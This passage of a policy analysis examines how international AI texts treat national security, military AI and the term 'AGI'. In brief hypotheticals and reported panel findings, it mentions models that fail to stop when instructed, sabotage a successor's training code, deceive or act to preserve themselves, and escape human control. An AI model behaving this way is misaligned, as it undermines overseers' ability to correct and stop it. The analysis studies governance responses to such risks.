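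On 18 April 2024, the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe proposed wording to that effect in *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (2024). The clause would let a state restrict the convention where AI activities were "necessary to protect its national security or national defence interests". The Assembly also wanted to delete the separate exemption for defence. Ævarsdóttir had based the new clause partly on an option in the December 2023 draft, so the negotiators had already seen something similar.

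Suppose an intelligence service wants to use a frontier model to read intercepted messages. Under the adopted clause, the state can set aside all the convention's duties as long as the activity relates to national security. Under the Assembly's clause, the activity would have had to be necessary for security. If the state also had to justify each restriction, as human rights treaties require, it could probably defend keeping the surveillance secret, but it would struggle to show that security required skipping testing or record-keeping.

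The governments did not accept the change. The exemptions in the adopted treaty are almost word for word those in the *Draft framework convention on artificial intelligence* (Committee of Ministers of the Council of Europe, 2024), which the Assembly had received in March. The treaty's reporting rules also favour security work. States must report how they deal with private companies, but Ævarsdóttir pointed out that they need not report their use of the national security exemption.

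The main reply to the critics is that human rights law still applies to exempted activity. The explanatory report accepts that security measures interfering with rights must have a legal basis and, where the relevant treaties require it, be necessary and proportionate. It also states that the defence exemption doesn't place military AI outside international law. CINGO anticipated this reply, arguing that countries outside the Council of Europe wouldn't have to follow the limits on security measures in the European Convention on Human Rights unless the AI treaty repeated them. The United States and Japan, for example, aren't bound by the Convention. Both are parties to the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has similar limits, but no international court enforces it.

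The reply is persuasive for surveillance in Europe, because someone whose rights a security service has violated can still take the state to the European Court of Human Rights. It is less convincing for frontier risks. The convention's exemptions remove the duties to test an AI system before first use, monitor it afterwards and document its risks, and human rights treaties contain no specific duties to replace them. If a defence agency loses control of a model, a court may eventually rule on the harm to particular people, but by then it is too late for testing to prevent it. Neither side said much about this danger in 2024, when they were arguing mainly about surveillance, policing and the conduct of war.

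### Separate talks on military AI

Other international texts cover only military AI. The UN General Assembly's *Artificial intelligence in the military domain and its implications* (2024), resolution 79/239, affirms that international law applies at every stage of military AI, from "pre-design" to decommissioning. It expressly excludes civilian AI. It encourages states to assess the risks, share knowledge and hold discussions, but imposes no rules on them. The Assembly's resolution 80/58, adopted the following year, also covers only military AI.

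The talks have mostly stayed at an early stage. Much of the debate in 2025 was about agreeing on terms and identifying concerns, according to Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin (2026) in *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook. The UN Secretary-General published a first report on military AI that year, and the General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges in 2026. Outside the UN, governments have met at the Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) summits, in The Hague in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The organisers moved the third summit from September 2025 to February 2026. The REAIM texts are non-binding and concern how armed forces use AI.

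Autonomous weapons are usually understood as weapons that, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without human intervention. States have discussed them at the UN for more than a decade, mostly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. A group of government experts has led the work since 2017, and its latest mandate is to draft elements of an instrument by consensus before the end of 2026.

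Bruun and colleagues report growing support for banning autonomous weapons that can't comply with the laws of war and restricting the rest. But governments still disagreed in 2025 about which weapons to include. China, Israel, Russia and the United States wanted to keep the word "lethal" in the group's description, while most states wanted to drop it because a weapon can injure people or destroy property without killing anyone. India, Japan and Singapore wanted to cover only weapons that identify targets as well as select and attack them. Others thought selecting a target already involved identifying it.

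They also argued over human control. Most states backed the phrase "context-appropriate human control and judgment", which lets the level of control vary with the circumstances. Austria and Pakistan thought the laws of war already required such control, while the United States saw it only as useful guidance on following the law. In September 2025, forty-two states announced that they were ready to move towards negotiations, but did not specify whether the result should be binding.

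The treaty's parties took up the matter at their review conference in Geneva in November 2026. By the midpoint, 98 states supported a binding instrument, according to Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. If all 98 were parties to the treaty, they were a large majority of its 128 members, but the conference decides by consensus. On 21 November, governments agreed to open a path towards an international agreement, according to The New Indian Express's *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026) reports that they could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding one. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to opposition from the United States and Russia. Experts now have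 two years to draw up a text, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026).

Even a strong treaty on these weapons would apply to only a small part of what armed forces can do with frontier models. A model that summarises intelligence, suggests where to send troops or breaks into a power company's network isn't necessarily part of a weapon that selects and attacks targets. The talks address a function that a system performs in war rather than the general abilities of a model, which its developer may have trained long before any army bought it.

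### A hospital, a ministry and the company itself

Imagine that the Council of Europe's convention is in force in an EU country, and a company there trains a frontier model. The company sells a system built on the model to a public hospital, which uses it to decide which patients need urgent care. It also supplies the system to the country's defence ministry, which uses it to plan operations. The company's engineers use the model to write code and help train a successor.

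| Text | Hospital | Defence ministry | Inside the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe convention | Applies in full | Does not apply to defence; optional for national security | State chooses how to address the risks; research on an unreleased successor is mostly exempt |
| EU AI Act | Applies | Does not apply to the ministry's defence use | Security carve-out does not apply; development before release is exempt |
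| UN panel and Global Dialogue | May examine it | May not examine military use | May examine it |
| UN military AI resolutions and REAIM | Do not apply | Apply, without binding duties | Apply only to work for military use |
| Autonomous weapons talks | Not relevant | Relevant only if the model is part of such a weapon | Relevant only to work on such a weapon |

The hospital is the simplest case. As a public authority, it must follow all the convention's rules. A private hospital contracted to provide public services would be in much the same position, but for an entirely private one the government could choose "other appropriate measures" instead. The AI Act also applies, and none of its security exemptions is relevant.

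Which rules apply to the ministry's system depends almost entirely on its purpose. Planning an operation is a matter of national defence, so the convention doesn't apply. If the ministry passes the system to an intelligence agency to look for foreign spies, the national security clause lets the state choose not to apply the convention. If it lends the system to the police for an ordinary fraud case, both the convention and the AI Act apply.

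The ministry's contract doesn't exempt the shared system from the AI Act, because the company also sells that system to a hospital. If the company offered a separate military version only to defence customers, the Act would exempt that version as an AI system, even if it ran on the same underlying model. On the literal reading of Article 2(3), the duties attached to the model would still apply, because the company continues to market the model to civilian customers.

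The engineers' work is harder to classify. The current model is already on sale, so the company can't easily describe it as a system "not yet made available for use". But work on the successor is still research and development, which the convention mostly exempts, and the AI Act also exempts development before release. If the current model inserts a flaw into its successor's training code, the same work may count as both use of a released model and research on an unreleased one.

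The three users also don't share what they learn about the model. Suppose the ministry's staff discover that it sometimes fails to stop when instructed. The fault probably affects the hospital's system too, but none of these texts requires the ministry to tell the hospital, the developer or a civilian regulator. The convention's duty to exchange information about risks doesn't extend to defence. The ministry might warn the developer because it wants a model that works, or it might keep quiet because knowledge of the fault would be useful to an enemy.

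### Frontier models as security assets

The convention's exemption for national security depends on what each state regards as its security interests, so it can expand without a change to the text. If a government sees the leading models as strategic assets, it can connect more activity to national security, such as protecting a model's weights from foreign spies or testing its hacking ability in a classified laboratory. Because the exemption applies to any type of entity, some of this work could take place inside the company that develops the model.

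The United States moved in this direction in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409 and a national security memorandum, NSPM-11. Neither can alter the convention, which the United States has signed but not ratified. If it did ratify, it could cite its own security policy as evidence that a project related to its security interests. Other states could object, but the treaty gives them no binding way to settle the question, only consultation and help with a friendly settlement.

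The exemption in Article 3(2) covers activities, not companies or models, so a government couldn't exempt a developer's hospital business just by calling the developer strategically important.

Treating AI as a security matter can also lead to stricter rules. A government that considers a model dangerous may test it more thoroughly than any treaty would require, restrict who can use it and make the developer guard its weights. This could reduce the risk of theft or misuse, but other countries would have to rely on the government's assurances. They would also be unlikely to learn about faults that affected their own hospitals and power companies.

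EU law leaves less room for the exemption to grow. The European Commission's Apply AI strategy of October 2025, which promotes the use of AI in industry and public services, includes defence among its sectors. If the strategy succeeds, armed forces will use more AI and a larger share of all use will fall outside the AI Act. But the Act exempts only systems for exclusively military, defence or security purposes, so a company that sells one system to both civilian and military customers can't rely on the exemption, however important the system becomes to national defence.

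## Why do the texts avoid the term "artificial general intelligence"?

None of the instruments described so far uses the term AGI to define its scope. The main reason is probably that governments have never agreed what AGI means or how to recognise it, so the term is poorly suited to deciding who has to follow a rule. That can't be the only reason, because diplomats use many other terms without an agreed meaning. Many people in these talks also doubt that AGI describes anything real, and where decisions need consensus, a few doubters can keep a new term out.

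### The words that governments use instead

The OECD, G20 and UNESCO texts of 2019 to 2021 refer simply to AI or AI systems. Narrower terms appeared in 2023, when the G7 wrote its code for "the most advanced AI systems" and the governments at Bletchley adopted "frontier AI". EU legislators chose "general-purpose AI". *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), the final report of an expert group that advised the UN Secretary-General, uses the same term.

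The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy AI" instead describes what governments hope AI will be. President Biden put it in the title of an executive order on 30 October 2023, the day the G7 published its code. Five months later it was in the title of General Assembly resolution 78/265, which the United States drafted. The phrase is hard to object to, but it doesn't help anyone decide which systems need stricter rules.

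| Term | Where it appears | What it refers to |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems | OECD principles, Council of Europe convention | Any machine-based system that infers its outputs from its inputs |
| The most advanced AI systems | G7 Hiroshima code | Leading foundation models and generative AI, with no threshold |
| Frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration, the September 2026 call for control | At Bletchley, the most capable general-purpose models and some dangerous narrow ones |
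| General-purpose AI | EU AI Act, *Governing AI for Humanity* | Models able to do a wide range of tasks |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI | General Assembly resolution 78/265 | A goal for all non-military AI systems |
| Super intelligence | White House statements since September 2026 | AI of any kind |

These terms would all cover a newly built AGI, except that the UN resolution wouldn't cover a military one. Calling a model an AGI wouldn't take it outside the convention's definition of an AI system. But none of the texts has a rule that takes effect or becomes stricter when a system becomes an AGI.

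The narrower terms come mostly from small groups of countries. The United Nations report compared seven non-UN AI initiatives, including the Bletchley Declaration, the Seoul ministerial statement and a G7 ministers' statement. It found that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, had joined none of them. Most members of the General Assembly therefore had no part in choosing the term "frontier AI" and have little reason to feel bound by it.

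### An attempt to bring AGI into the UN

The main effort to get the UN to use the term came from the Council of Presidents of the General Assembly, which consists of all the Assembly's former presidents. The Council can only advise, as it has no vote in the Assembly and no legal authority over any government. David Wood's blog post *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) compares it to Britain's House of Lords, though the Lords has more power because it can delay a bill.

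At its 2024 meeting in Seoul, the Council called for a panel of AGI experts. In its declaration, it listed existing efforts, including the OECD principles, the Bletchley Declaration and the Council of Europe's convention, and complained that they had concentrated on narrower forms of AI. This criticism was a little unfair, since the Bletchley Declaration was about frontier AI. The Council said the panel should focus on AGI "that has not yet been achieved" and avoid repeating work on existing systems.

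Jerome Glenn, who runs the Millennium Project, a futures research organisation, chaired the panel. The other members were the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, the Chinese policy scholar Lan Xue, Renan Araujo of Brazil, Joon Ho Kwak of South Korea, Mariana Todorova of Bulgaria and José Jaime Villalobos of Costa Rica. They delivered their report to the Council in Bratislava in April 2025 and published it on 28 May.

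They warned that AGI could emerge before the end of the decade and that setting up national and international governance would take years. They expected six bad outcomes if governments did nothing:

- a loss of human oversight that nobody could reverse
- help for states and terrorists in building weapons of mass destruction
- powerful cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- extreme concentration of wealth and power
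- threats to humanity's existence
- the loss of AGI's potential benefits, such as new cures

On the existential threats, the panel said that leading developers had no viable proposal for preventing them with high confidence.

The panel wanted a General Assembly session on AGI to consider four further proposals. A global observatory would track research and give member states early warnings. A certification system would identify AGI that was secure and trustworthy. A framework convention would set tiers of risk, with responses ranging from technical standards and licences to joint research facilities for the riskiest work. It would also draw "red lines or tripwires" for development. The UN would also study whether to create an AGI agency, perhaps resembling the International Atomic Energy Agency.

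The panel focused on AGI, but it cited deceptive and self-preserving behaviour in frontier models that already existed. Several of the dangers also don't require human-level ability at everything. A model that is excellent at finding software flaws could help attackers shut down a power grid even if it is poor at most other tasks. The report makes a better case for governing frontier models now than for waiting to see whether a system qualifies as AGI.

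The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025) announced that the panel had submitted its report to the Assembly's president and that official briefings should follow within months. Glenn writes in *AGI Governance and the United Nations* that the report then came up, along with UN reform and the choice of the next Secretary-General, at a dinner the Council gave for the Assembly's next president, Annalena Baerbock.

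A year after publication, the panel was still waiting for its special session. It had persuaded the former presidents, but its proposals needed the support of current governments. In May 2026, Glenn (2026) gave a list of items "For Discussion" in *Artificial General Intelligence*, a slide presentation for the Council. The list included a request by member states for the special session, a draft UN treaty on AI and AGI, on which Villalobos was leading work at the Future of Life Institute, and a resolution to have a group of willing states organise the study of an agency.

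Some governments took up a similar idea that September. The leaders' call for control of frontier AI included an institution and capability thresholds close to the panel's convention with tripwires, but framed them around frontier models. The change of wording alone doesn't explain why they took up the idea, since they were also reacting to recent incidents with AI agents.

### Definitions and tests

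The Council's 2024 declaration acknowledged that AGI has "no universally accepted definition", but defined it as a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code, act autonomously and solve many new problems at least as well as people. According to the Millennium Project, the panel's report defined AGI as systems that match or surpass human intelligence across a broad range of tasks, and did not require that they be able to edit their own code.

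By May 2026, Glenn had divided AGI into three stages. Early AGI matches or exceeds human intelligence in diverse cognitive tasks, and Glenn noted that some people think it already exists. Middle-stage AGI can repeatedly rewrite its own code and improve itself, and Glenn thought this stage could be two to five years away. The last stage is a transition to superintelligence beyond human control.

If a treaty required a licence to develop AGI, companies might need one today under the loosest of these definitions. Under the 2024 version, they might not need one for years, and each company would have an incentive to argue that its model still fell short. The definitions changed this much in two years among people who all want the UN to act on AGI, so 193 governments with conflicting interests would find it much harder to agree on one.

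Better measurement would help only partly. In June 2025 the OECD introduced AI capability indicators, which Glenn presents as a way to measure progress towards AGI. Even with perfect indicators, governments would have to decide which scores qualify as AGI. For example, they would have to decide whether the law should apply the term to a model that is superhuman at mathematics but unable to run a small office.

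But diplomats often use words that have no agreed definition. The United Nations report notes that "fairness", "safety" and "transparency" have none in AI standards, yet all three are common in AI declarations. The Council of Europe's convention doesn't define "national security" either, although whole fields of activity depend on it. Vagueness is tolerable in a statement of aims, and governments may welcome it where it leaves them more discretion. It is a much bigger problem in a rule that sets when a company's duties begin. The lack of a definition is therefore a good reason not to base a licensing requirement on AGI, but a weak reason not to ask a scientific panel to study it.

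### The wish for words that last

Drafters also like technology-neutral language, which doesn't tie a rule to one technical method. This is sensible because a treaty can take years to negotiate and longer to amend. UNESCO's drafters declined to define AI for a similar reason.

This is a weak reason to avoid "AGI", though, because the term describes what a system can do compared with people, not how it works. "Foundation model", which the G7 accepted in the Hiroshima code, is more closely tied to a particular way of building AI. "AGI" would become dated for another reason. Once many systems matched people in every area, the term would no longer distinguish the dangerous ones from the rest. "Frontier AI" would distinguish them better because its meaning changes as the technology advances.

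A related objection is that law should deal with systems that exist. In 2024 the Council itself said that AGI did not exist. Yet governments have sometimes acted early, as in 1995, when they agreed to ban blinding laser weapons before armies widely used them. They knew fairly precisely what they were banning, which is harder with AGI.

### Doubts about speculation and marketing

Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, provides the best evidence that experts at the UN resist the subject of AGI as well as the term. In remarks relayed by Glenn in May 2026, he regretted that the panel had no working group on AGI, though one group was looking at misalignment and related safety and security problems. Most members worried more about current harms, inequality, human rights and the environment. Bengio expected the panel to mention AI deception but not the loss of control that might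 result, because of "pushback" against more hypothetical risks.

That pushback came from both members with industry ties and ordinary academics, so commercial interest can't fully explain it. This account is one co-chair's view, relayed by a campaigner for AGI governance, and other members might describe the disagreement differently. The panel's first report, in July, did warn about the control of AI agents, so the doubters evidently didn't keep the problem out entirely.

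The complaint about speculation was more convincing in 2021 than it is in late 2026, when public models can complete many software tasks that would take a skilled person a full working day. It still has some merit as an objection to detailed rules for systems nobody has built, but much less as an objection to work on warning signs, since a government can prepare for an outcome it considers uncertain.

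Others regard AGI as a company slogan. Under the heading "What the Top AGI Experts Say", Glenn quotes Demis Hassabis, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, all of whom run AI businesses. A diplomat from a country without a large AI company might reasonably see the term as marketing. But "frontier AI" also had commercial backing before governments adopted it. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, a little over three months before Bletchley. Diplomats accept industry terms they find useful, so the marketing objection probably adds to other doubts about "AGI" more than it explains the term's absence.

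### How consensus treats a new word

In the UN talks on autonomous weapons, governments disagreed over whether to keep the term "lethal". Bruun and colleagues trace the dispute to states' interests in how much a future agreement should cover. The few states that wanted to keep the word could point out that it was already in the title and mandate of the expert group. Delegates then tried to resolve the problem by adding a sentence explaining that weapons without lethal effects were not excluded.

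Consensus therefore favours words already in the mandate, because every state must agree to add or remove a term. AGI is not in the mandate, so a single state can keep it out. The 2025 panel's special session might have changed that by giving the Assembly a formal text with the term in it.

This explanation fits what happened, but it is an inference from talks about weapons. A record of delegates deleting "AGI" from a draft AI text would be stronger evidence. Drafters may often have left the term out from the start because they expected objections, or because "frontier AI" already covered what they cared about.

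### "Super intelligence" in 2026

In September 2026 the United States adopted an even more ambitious term, for unrelated reasons. President Trump had complained about the word "artificial" at an AI summit in July 2025, insisting that the technology was "pure genius", according to Firstpost's *'It's pure genius'* (2025). The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), a June fact sheet on a new executive order, still used the term "artificial intelligence".

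Trump then announced that all US documents would say "super intelligence", or SI, saying that "artificial" makes intelligence sound "fake", according to Prokerala's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). His term covers AI of any strength, unlike the researchers' term "superintelligence", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom popularized in his 2014 book of that name.

After Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month, the White House said that the two presidents had agreed to use the new term, according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). China's account was cooler and did not include a promise to use the term. According to Xinhua's *China respects U.S. choice on what term to use for artificial intelligence* (2026), a Foreign Ministry spokesperson said that China "respects" the American choice and that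 the parties could seek consensus as the technology developed.

The two governments' lists of results also use different terms. In the lists quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House refers to a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents", while China's State Council refers to an "AI Dialogue" and "AI incidents". Translation doesn't explain the difference, because the Chinese-language list in a Hong Kong news agency report, 香港中通社's *中國外交部：尊重美方“超級智能”提法* (2026), also uses the ordinary word for artificial intelligence.

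The mismatch does little harm as long as both sides mean AI in general. But officials can't tell from either name what to report, and Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough for the channel.

The meaning of SI matters more for the presidents' November understanding on military AI. After they met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). This would limit systems that armies already have if SI means any AI, but none they are known to have if it means AI far beyond human ability. Bessent plainly meant any AI, as the Reuters report carried by AsiaOne explained, but an official reading his sentence in ten years might not know that.

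Bessent's public account gave no definition. China's record of the meeting is short and adds little detail, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). It is therefore unclear from the public record whether the two sides discussed a definition in private.

Chinese officials may be taking the older idea of superintelligence more seriously than their vocabulary suggests. Four days before Bessent spoke, *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. The China specialist Matt Sheehan, cited by jacquesthibs, called it the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet. But the article didn't call for slowing AI down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

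### Whether the missing word matters

Leaving out the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI) makes very little difference to what a rule can require. A treaty could require outside testing of any model that can carry out a cyberattack unaided, or that can train a more capable successor, without mentioning AGI. Laws that set a threshold of training compute don't need the term either. The September 2026 agreement used a far grander word but required nothing of companies.

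Limiting a treaty to AGI could even do harm. A model that helps a novice make a pathogen but can't manage a long project isn't an AGI under most definitions, so its developer would have no duties under the treaty. The Bletchley definition avoids this problem because it also covers some narrow systems.

The term has more influence over what institutions study. A panel without a mandate on AGI can focus on present harms and leave future systems to others, which is roughly what Bengio feared. Campaigners for the term are right that "AI systems" doesn't prompt officials to think about machines that could improve themselves or resist shutdown. A mandate that listed those abilities would do this better than the term "AGI", because panel members couldn't set it aside by arguing about whether AGI is possible.

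Glenn attributes one such list to the head of Microsoft's AI division, who would shut down a system once it could do four things without human involvement: improve itself by rewriting its code, set its own goals, acquire resources and act autonomously. Because the test requires all four, a system that could do three of these things but not set its own goals would not be shut down. Treaty drafters could instead make any two of the four enough to trigger an inspection, without having to define AGI.

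## Which governments and institutions have kept coverage narrow, and why?

The United States opposes international rules for AI developers more openly than any other government, but its opposition is only part of the explanation. Most organisations that write international texts on AI have mandates in other fields, and many work by consensus. China calls for shared rules but is unlikely to accept the outside inspections needed to enforce them. Many developing countries care more about getting access to AI, and richer countries without a frontier developer don't want to lose access to American models.

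### Mandates, consensus and expertise

An international organisation can only do what its members set it up to do. The OECD promotes economic growth and trade, UNESCO covers education, science and culture, the Council of Europe protects human rights and democracy, and the UN expert group on autonomous weapons covers only arms. None of them has the job of judging whether a civilian product is too dangerous to release, in the way that a medicines regulator judges a new drug.

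Mandates influence which questions officials ask. A human rights lawyer wants to know whose rights a system might violate, which is hard to answer before anyone has chosen a use for it. But an institution's mandate doesn't fully excuse narrow coverage. An engineered pandemic would threaten the right to life, so the Council of Europe could have required tests of frontier models while staying within its human rights mandate. The OECD's economic mandate didn't stop it from running the reporting framework for the G7's code on advanced AI.

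Consensus is a further obstacle, though the General Assembly can pass resolutions by majority vote. Bruun and colleagues note that majority voting is part of the Assembly's appeal for some states in the talks on autonomous weapons. Sponsors of resolutions on civilian AI have usually sought consensus anyway. They have a practical reason to do so, since a majority could outvote the United States or China but couldn't make either of them regulate its companies, but it makes the text weaker. Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, warn that UN talks on AI may settle on the lowest common denominator, a criticism others have made of the Global Digital Compact.

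The knowledge needed to write technical rules is also concentrated. Tanner and colleagues report that, according to the UN's scientific panel, the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. Most regulators can't test a frontier model on their own, so they rely on developers' reports or on access that developers grant voluntarily. Wilkinson and colleagues compare the €1 billion that the EU set aside to implement and enforce its AI Act with the largest cloud companies' capital spending in 2026, which an industry estimate puts at $527 billion.

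That comparison exaggerates the problem, since a regulator needs to test models, not build data centres. Britain launched its AI Security Institute with £100 million over two years, and the institute now runs some of the most informative tests of AI agents. Most UN members can't afford such an institute, so they would have to negotiate a capability threshold using evidence from companies or a few other governments.

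Roberts, Hine and colleagues (2024) blamed rivalry between states, dysfunctional institutions and disagreement over priorities. They still thought strengthening existing organisations was the most realistic way forward.

### The American case against global rules

*UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* (Klare, 2025) reports that at a UN Security Council debate on 24 September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI" by international bodies. Many other speakers, including South Korea's president and Britain's deputy prime minister, called for formal controls on military AI.

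The administration's main argument is about competition with China. On 13 September 2026, President Trump accepted that AI needs some regulation but worried about giving up the American lead, and argued that winning the race would help with the risks, according to ABC11's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made a similar argument in November, when he called the lead of American labs the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks, AsiaOne reports.

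Officials also argue that rules would slow growth and that American law is enough. At the UN's Global Dialogue in July 2026, the White House adviser Katie Strickland emphasised adoption and economic growth. Naharnet's *Trump says China, US both opposed to AI guardrails* (2026) reports that Trump wrote in September, "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the US Department of Justice). KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that Trump said governing AI jointly with Xi Jinping would hurt American companies.

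Trump repeated the objection to Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, though reports differ on his wording. IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026), which drew on White House pool reports, says he opposed "any form of robust regulation". Anadolu Ajansı's Turkish report, *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), has "globalist" instead of "robust". The difference matters because opposition to "robust" regulation would also rule out strict laws at home, while opposition to "globalist" regulation only repeats what Kratsios had said a year earlier.

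The administration is willing to sign international texts that promote trade and growth. It issued a joint statement on AI opportunity with 34 other countries in June 2026, according to Tanner and colleagues. The United States joined the Bletchley Declaration and signed the Council of Europe's convention under President Biden, so a later administration could change course again.

Wilkinson and colleagues offer the less flattering explanation that a country hosting many of the largest AI companies gains little from an agreement to restrain them, because it can regulate them itself. But no American law can make a developer in Beijing test its models before releasing them, so Bessent's complaint about Chinese models is an argument for an international agreement requiring such tests. Washington has so far preferred to restrict chips. Days before the Shenzhen speech, it moved to limit Chinese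 companies' remote access to advanced chips in other countries, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026).

### China's programme

China wants the UN at the centre of AI governance and presents itself as a partner for countries that lack AI. At a conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Xi called for shared governance rules and technical standards, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Premier Li Qiang had proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference a year earlier, and the organization will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. Asia Times counts AI partnerships with 28 nations, mainly in the global South. That would match the 29 signatories of the organization's founding agreement if China is one of them.

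Tanner and colleagues summarise what AI policy specialists said about the organisation at a closed discussion that July. Some pointed out that no Western governments and few African ones had signed, and described the organisation as more of an optics exercise than a source of clear commitments. They also suggested that China had done more for poorer countries by releasing open models than through diplomacy. A free Chinese model benefits a government that can't afford American ones, whether or not the organisation ever adopts a rule.

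The programme is weak on enforcement. Wilkinson and colleagues argue that China can't accept verification that requires giving outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes. This objection is weaker for the many Chinese models whose weights are already public, since anyone can download and test them. It still applies to training processes and unreleased models, which inspectors would most want to examine.

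Mutual suspicion between the United States and China makes it harder to agree on broader coverage. Asia Times reports that Chinese state media and commentators attributed Washington's interest in AI talks to fear of losing the race, and expected tighter controls on Chinese AI to follow. PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) describes each country as seeing the other as the problem. If each thinks the other is using safety as an excuse to slow it down, it will distrust even a sincere proposal for limits.

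### Developing countries and the Global Dialogue

Most developing countries have no frontier developer to regulate. Many put access to computing power, data and infrastructure ahead of writing their own rules, according to Wilkinson and colleagues, and they depend on the United States or China for technology. A rule that delays a new model could leave them worse off. They also have reason to distrust an agreement that lets the countries with frontier models decide who else may build them. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty created a similar division when it recognised five nuclear-armed states and banned its other members from having nuclear weapons.

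The best evidence of how priorities differ comes from the consultations before the Global Dialogue, which drew more than 1,500 written submissions over six months. Tanner and colleagues report that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first.

This fits the UN's membership, in which developing countries are a large majority. But a ranking doesn't show that governments oppose safety rules, or how far apart the two priorities were. "Safety" also may not have meant only frontier risk, because one of the dialogue's four themes was "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI", which can cover more ordinary faults such as unreliable or biased results.

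The two priorities also overlap, because a country that trains its own evaluators builds capacity and can check a foreign model before its hospitals rely on it. The leaders of Kenya and South Africa signed the September 2026 call for control of frontier AI, which included a request for access to trusted evaluation in every region.

The dialogue's co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia, later published a summary. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* lists the summary's recurring themes as closing AI divides, strengthening capacity and infrastructure, protecting human rights and children, and international cooperation. It also mentions calls for investment in computing power, data and skills. Frontier risk isn't among the themes CADE lists, which suggests it wasn't prominent. The co-chairs may still have covered it, since one of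 the thematic sessions was about safety.

Tanner and colleagues describe a forum of all 193 member states, but CADE counts delegations from 163 countries. Several specialists saw the forum as the first real chance for governments in the global South to influence the direction of AI governance, while others found the discussion too abstract.

### The middle powers

Countries such as Britain, France, Germany and Canada have economic and diplomatic weight but no frontier AI developer. Many are counting on AI for growth. Wilkinson and colleagues report that France and Germany successfully lobbied to weaken the AI Act's requirements for foundation models because they worried about competitiveness. Britain's government promised AI regulation but then focused on attracting American investment.

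In the summer of 2026, the US government held up the release of Anthropic's model Fable 5, which reminded other governments how much they depend on Washington. Tanner and colleagues report that many members of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American frontier models. The EU, Germany and the Netherlands had joined the initiative in June. A government that depends on Washington for this access will hesitate to propose a treaty that Washington would see as an attack on American companies.

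Dependence can also be a reason to want rules. A country that can neither replace nor inspect the models its public services use would gain a lot from a right to information about those models. Three months after the EU and Germany joined Pax Silica, the president of the European Commission and Germany's leader signed the September call. The Dutch government signed the Paris Declaration in November. These governments are hedging sensibly, but so far they have asked for oversight only in non-binding texts.

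### From safety to "action" and "impact"

The AI summits changed direction as their hosts changed. Britain's 2023 summit at Bletchley concentrated on frontier safety, and the Seoul summit in May 2024 added innovation and inclusivity. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit, and a year later India called its meeting the AI Impact Summit. India divided the preparatory work among seven groups, only one of which was about safe and trusted AI.

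The Paris statement dealt mainly with inclusive and sustainable AI. About sixty countries signed it, including China and India, but the United States and the United Kingdom declined for nearly opposite reasons. Vice President JD Vance warned the summit that excessive regulation could kill a growing industry, while the British government wanted more practical detail on global governance and more attention to national security. Britain's refusal is therefore poor evidence that it wanted frontier risk left out.

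Critics thought the Paris summit had wasted a year. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called it a missed opportunity. The critics' best evidence is that ministers in Seoul had planned to work on proposals for severe-risk thresholds before the Paris summit, but no agreed thresholds followed.

Supporters of the change reply that Bletchley's short guest list was a weakness. A summit that offers nothing on jobs, energy or access gives most countries little reason to attend, and rules written by a few rich countries may have little authority elsewhere. Paris attracted about twice as many signatories as Bletchley, which is a gain for later talks, but the larger group hasn't yet agreed on anything that frontier developers must do.

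### The talks of late 2026

In late 2026 the heads of AI companies briefed the UN Security Council. Unlike the General Assembly, the Council can bind every UN member. But the United States and China can each veto a binding decision, so their direct talks matter more than the briefing.

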